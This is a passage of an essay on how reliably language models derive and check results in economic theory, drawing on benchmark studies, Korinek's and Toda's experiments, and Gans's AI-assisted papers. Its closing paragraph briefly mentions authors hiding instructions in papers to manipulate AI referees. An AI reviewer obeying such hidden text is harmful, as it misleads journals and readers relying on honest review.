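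Their own table contains good news for Korinek, whose printed examples came from o1-preview. Adding two clauses to a problem lowered GPT-4o's score by seven points but didn't lower o1-preview's, which is encouraging for derivations, where length is much of the difficulty. Adding an irrelevant fact lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 15. That is a clear improvement, but a model that gets nearly a quarter of grade-school problems wrong when they include an irrelevant fact still needs supervision.

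### How well the objection has lasted

The finding about new numbers is weak. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) tested each model's change in score separately. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. o1-preview's score did not change significantly. Its original score comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of about two points, so its fall of 3.3 points could plausibly be due to chance alone. Across all the models together, Ivanova and colleagues did find some evidence of a small decline.

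Ivanova and colleagues also suggested that larger numbers explain part of the fall in accuracy. In the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed in full, the new numbers are larger than the originals. For example, a total of 62 in the original question becomes a number between 100 and 500. Small models make more mistakes when adding longer numbers, even if they have chosen the right operations. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower the accuracy of one such model, Phi-3.5-mini, by 4.5 points. Its accuracy across the whole test actually fell by 5.9 points.

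In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend a different statistical test, which treats the score on the original questions as an exact benchmark. They accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues. Ivanova and colleagues have the better argument, because 100 questions can't measure a model's accuracy exactly.

The drop in accuracy from irrelevant facts held up under that scrutiny. All the models did significantly worse, and Ivanova and colleagues considered this the most interesting part of the study. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) later challenged the finding by rerunning the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their irrelevant facts, so the rerun used new ones that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. With all of these included, accuracy fell about as much as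 in the original study.

GPT-5.5 then sorted the added facts by whether a reasonable reader might think they mattered, and classified only 117 of 945 as truly irrelevant. On those questions the models' scores fell by zero to two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. Better models can't explain the change, because the GPT-4o in the rerun was the version current in 2024. The wording of the questions can explain it, since someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may well want them left out of the count.

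This is a reasonable objection to the kiwi question, but the filter may remove exactly the questions that expose the weakness. A model that can't tell that a fact is irrelevant is likely to label it ambiguous. One of the rejected facts was that an item had been on sale at a different price the month before. Liam's question is very similar, and o1-preview plainly got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 also sorted the facts and would have kept 36 percent of them instead of 12, although the drop wasn't significant with its selection either. With so few questions, the test could also miss a real loss of a few points.

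The rerun makes it hard to argue that current models fail whenever a problem contains a distraction. It left out o1-preview, so it doesn't show whether that model was dependable in 2024. Under either reading, an economist using a model runs the risk that it will build a stray remark into the derivation without checking whether it is relevant.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency directly, and on much newer models. Kelly and colleagues, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers checked whether each of 18 models answered correctly across repeated tries and across the variants.

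The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, their average fell to 85.8 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. All five solved every family of questions at least some of the time, so the drop reflects inconsistency rather than inability. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least sometimes and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. An economist who uses a cheaper or faster model may therefore get much less consistent answers than the best scores suggest.

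The exam understates how reliably models do derivations, for two reasons. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. If the five best models' errors divide in the same way, only about one in a hundred of their answers was wrong for any other reason. Longer reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures, which fits Korinek's view that reasoning models improved most in work like algebra.

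The part of the exam closest to algebra has only 32 questions on manipulating symbols strictly by rule and 12 on basic arithmetic. Scores on such short questions also don't measure how often a reasoning model catches its own mistakes in a long derivation.

### Measuring reliability on the consumer's problem

The design of GSM-Symbolic would transfer easily to the derivation that GPT-4 got wrong. A researcher could vary the names of the goods, the form of the utility function and the order of the assumptions, and add an irrelevant fact such as the consumer's income last year. For the CES version, a program could then mark the answers. It would choose values for α, ρ, income and the two prices, compute x₁ and x₂ from the model's formula, and check that they use up the budget and satisfy

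(α/(1−α))·(x₁/x₂)^(ρ−1) = p₁/p₂.

With α = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and equal prices, GPT-4's answer of 50 units of each good gives 4 on the left side and 1 on the right, so it fails. The correct quantities, about 94.1 and 5.9, make both sides 1. A few random draws would catch nearly any wrong formula, but not a correct formula reached by a faulty argument.

Such a test would need 299 correct derivations in a row to show, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that a language model fails less than one time in a hundred. The derivations would also have to resemble the ones economists need, because a perfect record on the consumer's problem wouldn't establish the error rate on an unfamiliar economic model.

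## What dependable derivation does and does not automate in economic research

Even with a model that never made an algebra mistake, an economist would still have to choose the question, decide what to assume, judge whether the argument holds and explain what the result means. Korinek discussed this division of labour in 2023, 2024 and 2025. He rated the models' mathematics more highly each time but still left the judging to people.

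### From micro-tasks to research assistants

In 2023, Korinek valued LLMs mainly for automating "micro tasks", which come up many times a day but are often too small to hand to a human assistant. He applied David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, that each party should do what it is relatively better at, so LLMs should generate content and people should evaluate it. He expected researchers to become more like advisers, who pose questions and judge the output. Later they would "rubber-stamp" a growing share of it, and eventually LLMs might become researchers themselves. He left open whether theory would be automated last, because theorists' abilities are hard to replicate, or first, by an LLM tuned for mathematics.

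In December 2024, Korinek warned that if research took less work to produce, the bottleneck might move from generating ideas and results to assessing them. He also suggested that economists might do better to postpone some projects, because AI could soon make them far easier.

By August 2025 Korinek was writing about AI agents, which he recommended supervising as a professor supervises research assistants. He found that they sometimes misapplied theoretical frameworks and repeated common misconceptions from their training data. He wrote that the automation of economic research is only a matter of time if AI reaches human level in every cognitive domain, but he also expects questions such as which problems deserve investigation to remain "irreducibly human". These predictions are hard to reconcile, though both can be true if choosing a problem depends on what people value rather than on skill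 at research. Even then, an AI that surpassed economists at everything else might also be better at finding out what people value.

In September 2025, Korinek, who called himself an applied theorist, told Tim Sablik of *Econ Focus*, the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that since about autumn 2024 reasoning models had saved him a lot of time deriving and proving results in economic models. His account adds to the two conversations he printed in 2024 because it covers about a year of ordinary work. He gave no figures, though, and he still checks the output as he would check a research assistant's.

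Sablik also asked whether relying on AI would erode researchers' skills. Korinek replied that economists no longer need a farmer's muscles, and that people do less mental arithmetic now that they have pocket calculators. The calculator is a poor comparison as long as someone has to check the models' work, because an economist who stops deriving equations may also stop noticing errors in them. Even Korinek, with long practice, overlooked a missing discount factor in 2023.

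### Which steps the examples cover

A theory paper involves roughly five steps. In Korinek's two main examples, the models did little beyond the derivation:

| Step | Consumer's problem, 2023 | Interest-rate problem, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Korinek | Korinek |
| Assumptions | Korinek chose the preferences, GPT-4 wrote the equations | Korinek, who also gave a hint |
| Derivation | GPT-4, with errors | o1-preview |
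| Checking | Korinek | Korinek |
| Interpretation | None | One sentence from o1-preview |

The evidence from competitions has the same limit, because the organizers set the questions, whereas an economist starting a paper has to find the question first. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a far greater achievement than either derivation, but it also answered a question that people had already posed and considered important.

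### How much time faster derivation saves

Suppose that derivation takes 20 percent of the time an economist spends on a project, and that a reasoning model makes it ten times faster. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Let s be the share of time spent on derivation, k the factor by which it speeds up, and c the extra time for checking the model's work, as a share of the original project. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

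1 / (1 − s + s/k + c).

With s = 0.2, k = 10 and no extra checking, the project takes 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of its original time, so it is 1.22 times as fast. If checking takes half as long as the original derivation did, c is 0.1 and the speed-up falls to 1.09.

| Assumed change | Share of original time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation ten times faster | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| The same, plus extra checking | 0.92 | 1.09 |
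| Derivation instantaneous, no extra checking | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Derivation ten times faster, other steps twice as fast, plus extra checking | 0.52 | 1.92 |

Even instantaneous, perfect derivation can't speed up the work by more than a factor of 1.25, because the other 80 percent remains. Making the other steps twice as fast would speed it up much more.

The same arithmetic applies to Korinek's advice about postponing projects. A 12-month project would take about 9.8 months with the faster derivation, or 11 months with the extra checking. Waiting more than about two months for such a model, or one month if its work needs the extra checking, would therefore delay the result. Postponing makes more sense if the economist expects AI to speed up the other steps too, or has something else to work on in the meantime.

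The speed-up stays small only if checking remains laborious, the other steps remain slow, and economists use the saved time to finish the same projects sooner rather than to attempt more. By 2026, all three conditions had become less certain.

### Using models to check theory

Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested models on four published papers with errors that he had helped to identify or correct. The papers were by Tirole, by Kocherlakota, by Miao and Wang, and by Stachurski and Toda himself. He uploaded each one, asked about the key result and then challenged the answer. These were the first responses:

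| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole, 1985 | Endorsed the proof | Endorsed the result | Endorsed the result, flagged other gaps |
| Kocherlakota, 1992 | Endorsed the proof | Mostly endorsed the proof | Found the error |
| Miao and Wang, 2018 | Accepted the claim | Rejected the claim | Rejected the claim |
| Stachurski and Toda, 2019 | Endorsed the proof | Endorsed the proof | Found key gaps |

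Kocherlakota's proof wrongly assumes that if a sequence never settles down, it must keep making upward jumps larger than some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t) swings between −1 and 1 forever, but its steps shrink towards zero. ChatGPT Pro found a similar counterexample, sin(log(t+1)), on the first prompt. It also proved the original result correctly, with an argument that Toda considers more elegant than the published correction, which he co-authored.

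Tirole's error had survived for more than 40 years in a paper with over 2,000 citations. His proof concludes that the interest rate approaches a particular value, without ruling out a path on which capital shrinks to zero and the interest rate rises without limit. Every model missed this at first. After Toda questioned the step, ChatGPT Pro agreed that it was unjustified, and after several more prompts it gave a counterexample with a complete proof. Toda had turned off its memory and web search, and its counterexample differed from the one he had published with Pham that month. This difference suggests that the model constructed its own, although a working paper had been public since July 2025.

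Toda concludes that no model located a true error "without substantial human guidance". That is right for Tirole's paper but too strong for Toda's results as a whole, since ChatGPT Pro needed only the opening prompt for two of the other proofs. However, those prompts named the proposition to check, and corrections to both papers had been public for years. Toda's results fit the narrower conclusion that investigating a suspicious step takes much less work with a model, but an economist can't count a model's first verdict of "correct" as a check.

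There are also better ways to use a model as a checker than asking it a single question. In an August 2026 video series for economic theorists, Fedor Sandomirskiy of Princeton advised never using the same session to produce work and check it. According to the summary of Markus' Academy's *AI for Economic Theorists & Mathematicians Mini-Series* (2026), he recommends a separate verifier, and even a third model to judge between the verifier and the prover. Toda didn't test this setup, which might have caught more errors.

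Formal proof could further reduce the extra checking, and *EconCSLib* (2026) applies AI-assisted formalization in Lean to research in economics and computation. But with the numbers assumed above, removing the extra checking entirely raises the speed-up only from 1.09 to 1.22.

### Theory as a search for the right model

Pietro Ortoleva, Sandomirskiy's colleague at Princeton and co-presenter, explained why proof is a smaller part of economic theory than of mathematics. A mathematician usually wants to know whether a given conjecture is true, whereas an economic theorist wants to illustrate a mechanism and can change assumptions that don't bring it out. Ortoleva compares this to searching for a fixed point, a point that a procedure leaves unchanged. The theorist chooses assumptions, works out what they imply, and keeps revising them until they are defensible and the results give the desired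 insight.

According to Markus' Academy, Ortoleva considers frontier language models reliable at proving the results of an economist's typical model, but adds that the proofs may not be the ones the economist wants to submit, or should submit. He sees more value in using language models to attack an argument or to find the assumption that would make a false statement true. He thinks their most underused application is sketching, where an economist gives a vague intuition and asks for three minimal economic models that capture it, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. Sketching goes beyond derivation because it involves choosing assumptions.

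If developing a theory means searching through possible models, faster derivation may lead to better models rather than quicker papers. Suppose a theorist spends 20 days deriving the results of five versions of a model, at four days each. At ten times the speed, they could derive 50 versions in the same time, but only eight if each version also needed two days of checking. The theorist could check only the final version, but an unnoticed error in an early one might lead them to abandon a good model or pursue a bad one.

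Sandomirskiy reported a more striking success. He ran Sol Ultra, an OpenAI system, as a group of agents for 15 hours, and they solved a conjecture that he and his coauthors had worked on for a year. He had instructed the agents to pass any obstacle that held them up for an hour to a stronger model. Two other leading models had failed to solve the conjecture. Derivation was clearly the bottleneck here, so the 20 percent share assumed in the calculation would have been far too low. If derivation had been 80 percent of the project, making it ten times faster would have sped up the whole project by a factor of 3.6, not counting time spent checking the result.

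These are the experiences of two experts and don't give a success rate. On Korinek's question about theorists, they suggest that models can already do much of the proving, while deciding which results are worth having is still mostly up to the theorist. Ortoleva also warns that the less users know, the more they risk losing time on AI-driven detours.

### Correct algebra for the wrong game

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, spent 2025 testing how much faster he could produce whole papers with AI. His *Reflections on Vibe Researching* describes an earlier trial in which he used o1-pro to turn an idea into a paper in less than an hour, and *Economics Letters* published it. He then worked through his list of undeveloped ideas, using AI from the start and sending papers to journals as soon as he was satisfied with them.

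He worried about mathematical errors, so he checked the derivations carefully. The mistakes he missed were in the game theory, particularly about what each player knows and which equilibrium concept applies. An equilibrium concept is the rule for deciding which combinations of choices count as a stable outcome. Some of his papers claimed equilibrium results that were incomplete.

A textbook case shows how correct algebra can give the wrong answer. Two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities they produce. If they choose at the same time, each produces 1/3 and the price is 1/3. If firm 2 sees firm 1's choice before making its own, and firm 1 anticipates the response, firm 1 produces 1/2, firm 2 produces 1/4 and the price is 1/4. Both derivations are correct and could be verified in Lean, so an economist can choose between them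 only by knowing the industry.

In *pAI-Econ-claude*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a system to address this problem. LLM agents develop a theory in stages, other LLM agents look for particular kinds of failure and recommend revisions, and a researcher decides how to respond. The system always stops for the researcher to settle the equilibrium concept, because a mistake there would invalidate every later proposition, proof and welfare claim.

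The researchers compared the new system with ordinary use of the same model on five tasks in economic theory. Two evaluators, who didn't know which system had produced which manuscript, preferred the new system's work on four of the tasks. The average severity of failures fell from 1.58 to 1.16, and the rating for usefulness rose from 2.60 to 3.10. The largest gain came in a task on nutrition labels, where one check rejected a false premise that the market was a monopoly and another led to the revision of a false claim about welfare. The evaluators preferred the ordinary version on a task about human capital, where the new system oversimplified the economic mechanism and left the main formal errors in place.

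With only five tasks, a given version would win at least four about 19 percent of the time even if the two were equally good and each preference were a coin toss. The new system also has the researcher intervene at set points, so the result doesn't separate the value of the automatic checks from that of the extra human attention. The nutrition-label case is more informative than the averages because in it a model caught a bad assumption, which is one of the steps that Korinek's derivation examples left to him.

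### More papers for the same referees

Gans produced many working papers over the year. A few were accepted, though not by leading journals, and journals invited revisions of a few others. AI saved him effort, as he had expected, but difficulty used to make him ask whether a project was worth continuing. Without that check, he finished papers on weaker ideas, including waiting at the airport and leaving a theatre, and added sections that weren't worth reading to better papers. He now plans to wait at least a month before releasing anything.

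Gans calls the attempt to do research quickly with little human input a failure. This finding comes from one economist using 2025 models, with no comparison group. His belief that human judgment will remain essential even if LLMs improve greatly is a forecast. He still intends to use AI from the start of his projects and says the latest models are far better than o1-pro.

One of Gans's trials shows that a language model can produce a paper much faster than an expert can evaluate it. TaxProf Blog's *Using ChatGPT to Write Whole Law Review Articles?* reproduces his prompt, a single sentence asking for a paper that the leading journal *Econometrica* would publish. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote one in about 19 minutes. Gans, an experienced theorist, had no idea whether it was nonsense. Gemini rated it scientifically coherent, but Toda's experiments with flawed proofs show that another model's approval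 is weak evidence.

If every economist wrote 1.22 times as many papers and total refereeing time stayed the same, each paper would get 18 percent less. Careful reading is already scarce. Ten reviewers and advisers at four journals evaluated Toda's 2019 paper, and as far as he could tell, none of them had read the flawed proof. Gans says a referee always noticed his equilibrium errors, but rarely more than one did, and he can count only the errors that somebody caught. If each of three referees independently has a one in three chance of noticing such an error, all three will miss it about 30 percent of the time.

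Toda argues that a reasonably competent person with a frontier model would probably evaluate a theory paper's internal logic better than a typical referee. Some journals forbid referees to upload submissions to AI models, mainly to protect confidentiality. Toda considers this ban outdated and suggests that journals ask authors to post their papers publicly first. Public posting would remove the confidentiality concern, but authors can still try to manipulate an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in the text. Korinek cites work by Gans suggesting that this tactic might do some good by discouraging journals from relying too heavily on automated reviews.
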